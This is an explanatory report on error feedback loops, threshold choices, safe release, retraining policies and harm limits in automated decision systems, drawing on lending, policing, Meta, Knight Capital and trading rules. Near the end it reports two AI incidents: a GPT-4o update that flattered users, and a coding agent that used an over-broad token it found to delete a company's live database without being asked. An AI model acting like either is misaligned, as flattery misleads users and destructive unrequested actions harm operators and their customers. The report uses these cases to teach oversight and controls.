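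Reject inference may not break the cycle. *The price of a weak shadow variable* cites research by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that such methods can raise accuracy over repeated retraining while recall collapses. A lender that tracked only overall accuracy would think the system was improving.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues use an urn of coloured balls to explain how small differences can grow. In their example, a police force has one officer and two areas, A and B. The balls represent crimes recorded so far, red for A and black for B.

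1. Each day, the force draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back.
2. The officer patrols the area that matches the colour.
3. If she finds a crime there, the force adds another ball of that colour.

An area with more recorded crimes gets more patrols, which find more crimes to record. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. If patrols were divided in proportion to these rates, A would get about 48% of them. Ensign and colleagues prove that in their model, B's share instead approaches 100%. Even if the two areas have identical crime rates, the long-run split depends on chance and on the crime counts the model starts with.

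Residents' crime reports help because they enter the records whether or not an officer is there. In the same example, if reports have 10% of the weight in the data and patrol discoveries 90%, area A ends up with about 38% of the patrols. At equal weights, it gets 46%, close to the right share. These figures assume that residents of both areas report crime in proportion to the true crime rates, which is optimistic.

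Ensign and colleagues show that changing what goes into the records removes the feedback loop. A crime found in an area that gets nine in ten patrols should count for less than one found in an area that gets one in ten, which is the same principle as inverse-probability weighting. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) states the general rule that a model's decisions can't distort its retraining if cases join the training data regardless of what it decided. A marketplace satisfies this rule if it trains its filter on randomly selected listings, both blocked and published, but not if it trains only on appeals.

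### When a prediction changes what happens

Decisions can change how people behave, as well as what an organisation can see. If a lender considers a borrower risky and charges more interest, the higher payments make default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) study predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict, and ask whether a model that is repeatedly retrained eventually stops changing.

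A simple example shows how it can. Suppose 5% of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point of real defaults through higher interest:

actual default rate = 5% + 0.5 × predicted default rate

Suppose a lender's default rate is 5% plus half a point for every percentage point of defaults it predicts. If it predicts 4%, it sees 7%. It retrains its model and predicts 7%, but sees 8.5%, then 9.25% after the next retraining. The rate approaches 10%, where the prediction matches the result and retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. If each predicted point added 1.2 points of defaults instead of half a point, the rate would go from 9.8% to 16.8% to 25.1% and keep climbing.

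Their theorem guarantees that retraining settles if three conditions hold:

- **Limited sensitivity.** A small change in the model changes the population's data only slightly. The number ε measures how strongly the data respond.
- **Smooth loss.** The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions, and small changes in the data must change its slope only slightly. The number β limits this effect.
- **Strongly convex loss.** The loss has a single lowest point and rises steeply enough on either side. The number γ measures how steeply.

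Retraining then converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the lending example, with squared error as the loss, this factor is 0.5, so each round at least halves the gap. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the conditions fails. Neural networks usually fail the third. They may still settle in practice, but the theorem does not show that they will.

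Predictions can also settle at a point where outcomes are poor. At 10%, the lender's predictions are accurate, so an audit comparing them with the true outcomes would find nothing wrong. But half of the defaults happen only because of the interest rates the lender charged based on those predictions. To discover this, the lender would have to offer a lower rate to randomly chosen borrowers and compare their default rate with that of the others.

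The theorem also assumes that the organisation sees everyone's outcome. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows, even when nobody changes their behaviour. In their example, every applicant would repay, but the system accepts only the 10% who have a certain characteristic. Because everyone accepted repays, retraining gives that characteristic the greatest weight the model permits, although complete data would give it none.

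Valdrighi and colleagues suggest keeping refused applicants in the training data and assuming the worst plausible outcome for each. If the lender believes that an applicant's chance of repaying is between 60% and 80%, training uses whichever end of that range gives the model the larger penalty. This keeps the model within a limited distance of the stable model, and the distance shrinks as the lender sees more outcomes or narrows its ranges. In simulated lending, the method's results were close to those obtained with complete outcomes. The method still depends on the ranges containing the true chances of repayment, which a lender can't confirm without approving some of these applicants.

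### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use must eliminate or reduce this risk "as far as possible" and address any such loops with suitable mitigation measures. The EU has postponed this rule along with other high-risk duties.

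The Act's rule on systems that continue to learn is narrow. The high-risk list includes assessing people's creditworthiness but explicitly excludes detecting financial fraud, so the rule doesn't cover the payment filter that blocks a whole country. It is also unclear whether a credit model "continues to learn" if engineers retrain it by hand once a quarter, although its mistakes can become entrenched in the same way. The article doesn't prescribe a method either. A lender could use random approvals, reweighting or worst-case training, and would have to justify its choice by showing what it knows about the people it refused.

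## How do review findings lead to a changed system?

When moderators find 50 wrong blocks in a sample of 1,000, the marketplace knows roughly how often its filter errs, but not what to change. Somebody has to open the 50 cases, look up their log entries and sort them by cause. Suppose the result looks like this:

| What the cases share | Wrong blocks | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores between 0.80 and 0.90 | 30 | Threshold too low | Raise the threshold |
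| Low scores, but a battery rule matched | 8 | Software fault in a recent release | Correct the rule or roll back |
| No photographs in the stored inputs | 5 | Bad data from the upload service | Repair the service and rerun the cases |
| Moderators disagreed about the verdict | 4 | Unclear policy | Rewrite the policy |
| Refillable perfume bottles, a new product | 3 | Input drift | Add examples and retrain |

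Retraining a model on moderators' verdicts can make it worse if the moderators disagree about what a policy means, because the model learns from their inconsistent decisions. When the marketplace bans a product, there are no past examples of the new violation to train on, so engineers add a rule that takes effect the same day and retrain the model later.

When the filter still ranks listings correctly, recalibrating its scores on a few hundred recently reviewed cases can replace retraining and takes less work. But if harmless perfume bottles score higher than real counterfeits, the ranking is wrong, and no recalibration or threshold can separate the two.

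Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that bad data and drift can raise the error rate in the same way, but only drift is a reason to retrain. A model retrained during the photograph outage would learn to work without photographs, and would probably perform worse once they came back. Their software checks the inputs for missing values, numbers stuck at one value, and averages far from normal. It also checks how much a number usually changes from one case to the next, because a fault that shuffles values leaves their average unchanged.

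### Raising the threshold

Thirty of the 50 wrong blocks scored between 0.80 and 0.90. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would prevent them, but it would also let through the real violations in that range. The table uses invented counts to show the effect of three thresholds on a day with 20,960 violations.

| Threshold | Blocked | Wrong blocks | Missed violations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
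| 0.70 | 22,000 | 2,300 | 1,260 | 89.5% | 94.0% |
| 0.80 (current) | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,960 | 95.0% | 90.6% |
| 0.90 | 18,500 | 400 | 2,860 | 97.8% | 86.4% |

Moving from 0.80 to 0.90 spares 600 lawful listings a day and lets through 900 more violations. If p is the chance that a listing breaks the rules, blocking it does more good than harm when

p × cost of a missed violation > (1 − p) × cost of a wrong block

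Of the 1,500 listings that score between 0.80 and 0.90, 60% break the rules. If a missed violation does €10 of harm and a wrong block does €20, blocking one of these listings prevents €6 of harm on average and causes €8, so the marketplace should raise the threshold. If a missed violation does €20 of harm and a wrong block does €10, blocking one prevents €12 and causes €4, so the marketplace should keep blocking them. It should also lower the threshold to 0.70, because 35% of the 2,000 listings just below 0.80 break the rules, and blocking one of those prevents €7 of harm on average and causes €6.50.

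The marketplace could set different thresholds for different products, raising the one for handbags and leaving the one for electric heaters unchanged. It could also have moderators check the 1,500 borderline listings before blocking them, which would take about 12.5 hours of work a day.

Before changing the threshold, analysts should review more cases from the score range the change would affect. The original sample contained about 75 blocks with scores between 0.80 and 0.90. About 40% of them were wrong, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 51%. Because a wrong block does twice as much harm as a missed violation, raising the threshold helps only if more than a third of the blocks in that range are wrong. If a review of 500 blocks also found about 40% wrong, the plausible range would narrow to about 36% to 44%, which is entirely above one third.

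### What happened when Meta raised its thresholds

Meta made this trade on a very large scale in 2025. According to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*, Meta's chief executive said its filters would need much higher confidence before removing anything. For less serious violations, Meta would wait for somebody to report a post. He acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" as a result.

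Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. Meta audited its automated systems and, when one made too many mistakes, switched it off while working on it. It gave other systems more signals, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. By the end of March 2025, mistakes in the United States had halved. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75% on a weekly basis.

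The digital rights group SMEX fairly objects that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. A platform that halves its removals also halves its mistakes, even if its filters are no more accurate. If better precision alone explained the 75% fall, an error rate of 10–20% would have dropped to 2.5–5%. Meta's worldwide rate later in 2025 was still about 10%. The comparison is rough, because the United States may have improved more than other countries, but it suggests that fewer removals explain a good part of the fall.

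Meta reported that the prevalence of most kinds of violation barely changed, but violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views at the end of 2024 to about 0.09% in early 2025. Meta attributed this rise both to people sharing more of this content and to its work on reducing mistakes. It attributed a further rise in the second quarter to the changes it had made to reduce mistakes, and improved its enforcement guidance in response.

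By the third quarter, prevalence was 0.19–0.20%, but Meta attributed most of that quarter's increase to new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples. Meta then adjusted its detection technology, and prevalence fell to 0.15–0.16%. It rose again to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, an increase Meta attributed to real-world events.

The reported share of views roughly tripled in 18 months, but outsiders can't tell how much of that came from the higher thresholds. Meta's reports compare one quarter with another, and the news, users' behaviour and the labelling all changed over the same period. The effect would have been much clearer if Meta had kept the old thresholds for a random few percent of posts and published the comparison.

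A better model can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, a system for detecting adult sexual solicitation found more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%. Meta gives no sample sizes, but says it deploys such systems only after they have consistently outperformed its existing methods.

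### Releasing a new version safely

Suppose the marketplace's engineers have corrected the battery rule and retrained the model. They can release the new version in five steps:

1. Test on separate cases. Engineers run the new version on past listings with known answers, which they kept out of its training data. The lamp-maker's listings belong in this test set, so that nobody brings the old fault back.
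2. Run a shadow test. For a few days, the new version judges live listings alongside the old one, but only the old version's decisions take effect.
3. Release to a small share. The new version decides for a random 1% of sellers, and the old version decides for the rest.
4. Compare the two. Moderators review samples from both groups without knowing which version made each decision. Because both versions are running on the same days, a December rush of toys affects them equally. If the new version does well, engineers increase its share in stages.
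5. Keep a rollback ready. Engineers keep the old version in working order and agree in advance which results will trigger a return to it, and who can order one.

A shadow test would have revealed the faulty battery rule before it blocked any lamps. Even without one, releasing the rule to 1% of sellers first would have caused about three wrong blocks on average instead of 310.

In a shadow test, moderators need to review only listings on which the versions disagree. Suppose that happens for 5,000 of a day's million listings. A random 200 of all listings would include about one disagreement, so moderators should instead draw 200 from the 5,000. If the new version is right about 120 of them and the old version about 80, then

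z = (120 − 80) / √(120 + 80) = 2.83

If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in 200 tests. The result doesn't show which kind of mistake the new version makes less often, so moderators should count wrong blocks and missed violations separately.

A shadow test can't show how sellers will react to the new decisions. In lending, it also can't show whether applicants accepted only by the new version would repay.

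A rollback can also restore old problems. The earlier rule set, R-57, didn't contain the battery rule, so returning to it would unblock the lamps but also allow sellers to list loose lithium cells. It would be safer to switch off the faulty rule and have moderators check battery listings until engineers correct the rule.

### Why a training case can't also be a test case

The 50 wrong blocks from the audit make excellent training examples because they are cases the model got wrong. But once the model has trained on them, its results on those cases no longer show how it will do on new ones. It might get all 50 right and still wrongly block lamps whose descriptions use different words. Precision measured on the audit sample would then rise from 95% to nearly 100%, while precision on a fresh sample might be 96%.

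Near-copies cause the same problem. If 39 of the lamp-maker's listings are in the training data and the fortieth is in the test set, the model has in effect already been trained on the answer. Engineers can avoid this by keeping all of a seller's listings on the same side of the split.

A test set becomes less reliable if engineers use it repeatedly to choose between versions, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose 20 versions are all 95% accurate and make unrelated mistakes. On the same 1,000 cases, the best of them will score about 1.3 percentage points too high by luck. Real versions share many mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but engineers should still confirm the winner's accuracy on fresh cases.

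The marketplace can use the same reviewed listings for both testing and training if it tests first. It scores the current model on a new batch of reviewed listings, records the result, and only then trains on that batch. The result remains a fair measure of the old model, and the next batch will test the new one.

### How a GPT-4o update passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

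OpenAI had followed much of the release procedure above. It had run the model on test datasets, asked experts to try it, and released it to a small number of users for comparison. The test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to go ahead with the release.

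The small release was a weak check because people often like being flattered. OpenAI's comparisons usually include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a signal that helped train the model could also count in its favour during testing. This resembles scoring a model on its training cases, and testing with new users doesn't help if they also reward flattery.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night engineers changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people were exposed to the faulty model for days even though the rollback was quick.

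Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early trial for users to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The commitment on testers' impressions addresses the failure most directly, because the experts had noticed something that the measurements did not show. It will work only if managers are willing to delay a popular update because a few colleagues dislike it.

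### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Some organisations retrain at fixed intervals, such as once a month. This is simple, but it wastes work when nothing has changed and delays the response to real changes. Others retrain when a drift detector raises an alarm, so the decision depends on an imperfect detector. Two papers from November 2026 tested more elaborate policies.

Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, treat retraining as a series of decisions. After each batch of 200 cases, their software either updates the model or waits. It uses a method called LinUCB, which predicts the reward from each option and adds a bonus for options it knows little about. The reward is roughly

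change in F1 − cost of running the update − penalty for updating + bonus for waiting when drift is low

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Valli V and Ji tested the policy on records of 120,000 flights, of which about 17.5% arrived more than 15 minutes late. Every policy used the same simple model to predict late arrivals and the same kind of update. The table gives averages over six runs.

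| Policy | Batches with an update | F1 | Total time spent on updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update every 10 batches | 9.9% | 0.172 | 2.29 seconds |
| Update after three high drift readings in a row | 11.5% | 0.155 | 1.85 seconds |
| LinUCB | 1.6% | 0.207 | 0.27 seconds |

LinUCB also had a higher F1 than a schedule that updated about equally often, so its advantage didn't come only from updating less. When true outcomes arrived up to ten batches late, it still updated rarely and its F1 didn't fall.

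But the flight model was too inaccurate for these results to show much about real systems. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of late and punctual flights it identified correctly, was 50.6% under LinUCB, compared with 50% for guessing. Calling every flight late would give an F1 of about 0.30, higher than any policy in the table. The saving in computing time was about two seconds over the whole experiment. The comparison with never updating is also uninformative, because the paper's table records zeros for it on every measure, although a model that never predicted a delay would have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

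When Valli V and Ji rewarded improvements in overall accuracy instead of F1, LinUCB made about 169 updates instead of 8, and F1 fell from 0.229 to 0.181. Finding the few late flights does little to raise overall accuracy. A marketplace's retraining software would have the same problem if it were rewarded for overall accuracy.

### Retrain, alert or roll back

Sadeghian and colleagues tested a policy that retrains a model only if a detector has flagged drift, at least 70% of the recent cases needed for training have known outcomes, and accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points. If there are signs of trouble but not all three conditions hold, the policy alerts a person and keeps the current model. A retrained model first handles 20% of cases, then all of them. The policy restores the old model if the new one does clearly worse or the inputs look corrupted.

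They compared this policy with six others on 13 datasets, with outcomes arriving 800 cases late. All the datasets used real data, but five had artificial faults added. The other eight included records of electricity prices, weather and insect sensors. Each policy earned a point for every correct prediction and lost points for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. The table shows average scores on four of the real datasets when each retraining lowered the score as much as one wrong prediction.

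| Dataset | Never retrain | Retrain on schedule | Retrain after an alarm | Three responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest types | 237,095 | 391,981 | 401,208 | 372,416 |
| Insect sensors, abrupt changes | 171,634 | 194,122 | 187,024 | 189,793 |
| Weather | 12,454 | 12,585 | 12,446 | 12,452 |
| Poker hands, almost no drift | 513,697 | 513,318 | 513,697 | 513,697 |

At this penalty for retraining, scheduled or alarm-triggered retraining had the best average score on every dataset, though other policies tied with it on the poker hands. Sadeghian and colleagues had expected the three-response policy to do best almost everywhere. The three-response policy did better when the penalty was higher. On four datasets, it beat scheduled retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and never retraining over a range of penalties. The ranges began at between 41 and 237 wrong predictions per retraining. Above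 roughly 1,000 to 2,000, it was better never to retrain.

The rollbacks also worked worse than hoped. One test subtly corrupted the inputs, a situation rollback is meant to handle. The policy rolled back about nine times per run but scored about 26,000 points less than alarm-triggered retraining, which scored about 327,000. Removing the trial release, which also made rollbacks impossible, improved the policy's score on 11 of the 13 datasets. The trials had rejected many new models that would have helped, and waiting for outcomes had delayed the good ones.

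The policy did avoid needless retraining. Across 30 runs on a dataset with one artificial abrupt change, it retrained 60 times before the change, compared with 510 times for alarm-triggered retraining. Some of those early retrainings may have been justified, because the original data also contained real drift.

These results are a good reason to test elaborate checks before adding them to inexpensive, routine retraining. They are weaker evidence against staged release in general, because the experiment covered drift and corrupted inputs but not a badly written rule. It also weighted every wrong prediction equally, so 40 wrong blocks for one lamp-maker would count the same as 40 spread over 40 sellers.

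The procedure also needs about 1,890 known outcomes for training and 900 for the trial release, so a marketplace that reviews 100 cases a day would need four weeks to complete one update. Counterfeiters might have moved on from a new trick by then, and a hand-written rule would be quicker.

No default setting was reliable either. Ten of 21 changes to the policy's settings improved results on one group of datasets and worsened them on another. A marketplace would do better to replay its own decision log under several policies than to copy someone else's thresholds.

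### Who has to approve a change?

An ordinary marketplace can usually change its listing filter without outside approval, but it should still handle changes differently depending on the judgement they require. Raising the filter's threshold blocks fewer legitimate listings but exposes buyers to more counterfeits, so someone responsible for the policy should approve it, not just the engineer making the change. An emergency rollback shouldn't have to wait for a meeting.

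In medicine, a regulator may have to approve the change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices get certain changes approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The agency's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended modifications, how they will be developed, validated and introduced, and their likely impact.

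Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new application for each one. For instance, the maker of a brain-bleed detector might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the retrained version only if it finds at least as many bleeds as before, with no more false alarms. If the company later wanted the software to also detect skull fractures, it would probably need a new application, because the plan didn't cover that use.

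The EU's AI Act treats some changes to a high-risk system as a "substantial modification". Under the text in DATUREX's *Recital 128*, the system counts as new if its intended purpose changes or if a change may affect its compliance with the Act. It must then go through a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes that result from a system continuing to learn in use are exempt if the developer determined them in advance and included them in the original assessment.

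This resembles the FDA's approach, but its limits are less clear. The exception describes systems that adapt automatically, so it may not cover a credit model that engineers retrain by hand every quarter. It is also unclear from the recital whether raising a threshold or returning to an earlier version could count as a substantial modification. The European Commission must issue guidelines on the subject (Future of Life Institute, *Article 96*). In June 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, described them as still in preparation. Until they appear, a lender would be wise to include its planned retraining, its range of possible thresholds and its rollback procedure in the first assessment.

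## What can be done when errors cause harm faster than review can find them?

A faulty system keeps making wrong decisions until somebody corrects it or switches it off. The damage it does in that time is its exposure:

exposure = decisions per hour × added error rate × cost per error × hours to detect and fix

Suppose a bad update makes the marketplace filter wrongly block an extra 1% of listings. The filter judges about 41,700 listings an hour, so it makes about 417 more wrong blocks each hour. If the fault starts just after the daily review, nobody finds it for 24 hours, and engineers then need four hours to repair it. In those 28 hours, the filter wrongly blocks about 11,700 extra listings. An automatic stop after one hour would limit the number to about 420. If each wrong block does €20 of harm, the total is about €233,000 without the stop and €8,300 with it.

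Reviewing more cases each day would hardly help, because the fault raises the share of blocks that are wrong from 5% to about 37%, which a moderator would notice after reading 30 of them. The marketplace needs a person or a program to check blocks sooner.

An organisation can limit the harm from a future fault by capping how many decisions its system makes in an hour, making each mistake easier to correct, or stopping the system sooner, though it cannot choose how severe the fault will be.

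### What the cost per error leaves out

Some harm can be reversed, as when the marketplace restores a blocked listing. Some can only be compensated with money, such as the lamp-maker's lost week of sales. Other harm can be neither reversed nor compensated, and no realistic "cost per error" figure covers it.

BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* reported in 2025 that tens of thousands of people had complained about Meta wrongly banning their Instagram and Facebook accounts, sometimes for supposed breaches of its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, describing lost photographs, damaged businesses and fear that the police might become involved.

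The scale of the problem is uncertain. BBC News' *Meta admits wrongly suspending Facebook Groups but denies wider problem* reports that Meta acknowledged a "technical error" that had suspended groups, but said it had no evidence of a significant increase in mistakes elsewhere. Meta restored one of the groups, which was for jokes about insects and had more than 680,000 members. Many users blamed Meta's AI, but the BBC could not confirm that it was responsible.

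Meta can restore an innocent person's account and could pay for lost business, but it can't undo the weeks they spent worrying about a police investigation. Putting an invented price on such harm makes it seem to differ only in size from the harm of a delayed lamp sale. A system that could cause irreparable harm fails the earlier tests for after-the-fact review and needs a control that acts before its decisions take effect.

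### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million, an average of $10 million a minute, because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The fault was in ordinary trading software, which did not use AI. The fullest official account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

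The software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. The old function relied on a running count of shares traded to determine when to stop. Engineers had moved that counter in 2005 without retesting the function.

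When 212 customer orders reached Knight Capital's eighth server, it kept sending new orders after it had traded enough shares to fill them. By the end, Knight had traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks and held about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also paid the wrong price.

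Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old function, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and people generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. At the average pace that morning, Knight would have passed that limit in about a second, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit.

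Staff then tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system from the market.

Knight's managers saw the problem almost at once, so faster detection alone wouldn't have saved the firm. It needed to stop the system sooner. A person who knows something is wrong may still spend half an hour looking for the cause while the system goes on making mistakes. It is safer to stop the system before looking for the cause, provided stopping is itself safe.

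### What trading rules require

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct market access to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch apparent duplicates and orders of an unreasonable price or size. For example, if a customer with a $50 million limit has already used $48 million, the broker's software should reject a $3 million order before it reaches the exchange.

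The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires the broker, with limited exceptions, to have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, so a customer can't switch them off. Surveillance staff must also receive trade reports immediately, so the rule combines limits before a trade with checks afterwards. Each year the broker must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

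Knight had been subject to the rule for about a year when its software failed. The firm had carried out reviews, and its chief executive had signed a certificate, though a drafting error made it defective. The SEC found that Knight's initial assessment had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they functioned, without considering what would happen if the order software went wrong. The obvious test would have been to send a large number of bad orders through a test system and see whether anything stopped them.

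The EU's rules for firms that trade by algorithm are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires several layers:

- Before an order goes out, software must check its price, value and volume, and limit how many messages the firm sends to the exchange.
- If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a preset number of times, the system must switch off until a designated member of staff switches it back on.
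- While trading continues, staff must monitor it live, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of a relevant event.
- In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. This is its "kill functionality".

Firms must also count every order towards a limit as soon as they send it, whether or not anyone has accepted it. Some of Knight's position limits did not include outstanding orders. The same mistake is easy to make outside trading. If a help-desk agent is limited to €1,500 of refunds an hour, but its software counts only refunds that the bank has confirmed, the agent may send many times that amount before the first confirmation arrives.

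Because controls can also block legitimate orders, the regulation lets a firm release a blocked order, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must verify the release and a designated person must authorise it. Firms must also be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorder in the market, because a trader's sudden withdrawal can do damage too.

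Exchanges can protect the market even if a trading firm's own controls fail. Under the EU rules reproduced by Better Regulation, trading venues must limit how many orders each member sends per second, and be able to suspend a member or cancel its orders. Exchanges can also undo some trades. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* describes how American exchanges amended their rules on "clearly erroneous" trades and introduced trading pauses for single stocks after the market crash of May 2010. But cancelling a trade can hurt an innocent buyer who has already resold the shares.

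These rules leave the hardest choice, the size of each limit, largely to the firm. They also don't guarantee consistent supervision. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets supervisor, issued a briefing on algorithmic trading in February because national authorities were supervising pre-trade controls, among other things, in different ways.

### Controls for everyday systems

Most of these controls have simpler versions that a marketplace or help desk could use. The table gives an example of each and its drawbacks when the system is working properly.

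| Control | Example | Cost when nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | The help-desk agent can't refund more than €50 at once | Customers owed more wait for a person |
| Rate limit | It can't send more than 100 refunds an hour | Refunds queue up after a warehouse fire |
| Automatic stop | The filter suspends a rule that blocks 50 listings in an hour | A good rule stops when violations surge |
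| Delayed effect | An account closure takes effect after 24 hours' notice | A fraudster has another day to operate |
| Undo period | A deleted file stays recoverable for 30 days | Storage, and private data that people wanted gone |
| Human approval | A person confirms each permanent deletion | Staff time, delay and careless approvals |

Hard limits and rate limits work even if nobody detects the fault. With the limits in the table, the agent can't lose more than 100 × €50 = €5,000 an hour. If it refunds only strangers and nobody finds out for 28 hours, the loss is at most €140,000. That may still be far too much, but the company can set a lower limit without knowing how the agent might fail.

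Rate limits are inflexible. If a fire destroys 5,000 customers' orders, an agent limited to 100 refunds an hour needs 50 hours to pay them all. As in the EU's trading rules, a named person, not the agent itself, should be able to raise the limit temporarily for that event.

Limits for each person are useful alongside limits for the whole system. A system-wide limit would miss a fault that blocks 40 listings out of a million, but a per-person limit could catch it if all 40 belonged to one lamp-maker and were blocked in a single evening.

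### How many false stops are worth tolerating?

An automatic stop needs a measurement, a threshold and a safe state to stop in. The marketplace could measure the share of listings that its filter blocks each hour, which is normally 2% and rises to 3% with the fault. Chance alone would move the hourly share by little more than 0.1 percentage points, so a threshold of 2.5% seems safe.

The share of listings blocked varies more than it would by chance alone. If a gang posts 300 fake handbags in an hour and the filter correctly blocks them all, the share rises to 2.7%. The filter would then switch itself off when the marketplace most needed it. A criminal who learned about the threshold could post obvious fakes to trigger the stop, then slip more convincing ones through.

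The harm from a false stop depends on how the marketplace handles new listings while the filter is off. If it publishes them all, about 790 violations an hour get through that the filter would have caught, which at €10 each costs €7,900 an hour. If it holds them all, nothing illegal gets through, but more than 40,000 listings an hour go into a queue.

A stop triggered by a real fault, on the other hand, prevents about 11,250 of the 11,700 wrong blocks, saving €225,000. Keeping the filter off during the four-hour repair costs about €32,000 in missed violations, so the net benefit is about €193,000. That is enough to cover 24 false stops lasting an hour each. If the marketplace expected one such fault a year, the stop would be worth having even if it triggered falsely every month.

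False stops do much less harm if the marketplace doesn't switch off the whole filter. It could automatically return to the previous version or suspend only the rule whose blocks have jumped. Suspending the battery rule after 50 blocks would have kept 260 of the 310 torches and lamps from being blocked, and the filter would have continued to catch counterfeits.

Frequent false stops also do harm that the arithmetic omits, because staff who have restarted a system after 20 false stops will probably restart it the next time without checking for a problem. The marketplace should record how often each type of stop is justified, and adjust the thresholds for those that rarely are.

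### A database deleted in nine seconds

AI agents can take actions that are much harder to reverse than blocking a listing. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that the deletion took nine seconds, which is too fast for any after-the-fact review to have stopped it.

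PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, explains that nobody had told the agent to delete the database. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and treated deletion as a reasonable step. It found an access token, which works like a password for software, on the user's machine. Railway offered tokens limited to one project, but this one gave access to everything in the account.

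Railway already gave customers who deleted a database through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used the API, the interface for programs, which deleted data immediately. The backups also disappeared from view. Railway recovered the data, but Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, and the recovery couldn't make up for the day rental companies had lost.

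Railway could have discovered the gap earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help after losing a database on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. The reply was accurate and described the same weakness that the agent later hit. Support teams should treat such cases as review findings as well as tickets to close.

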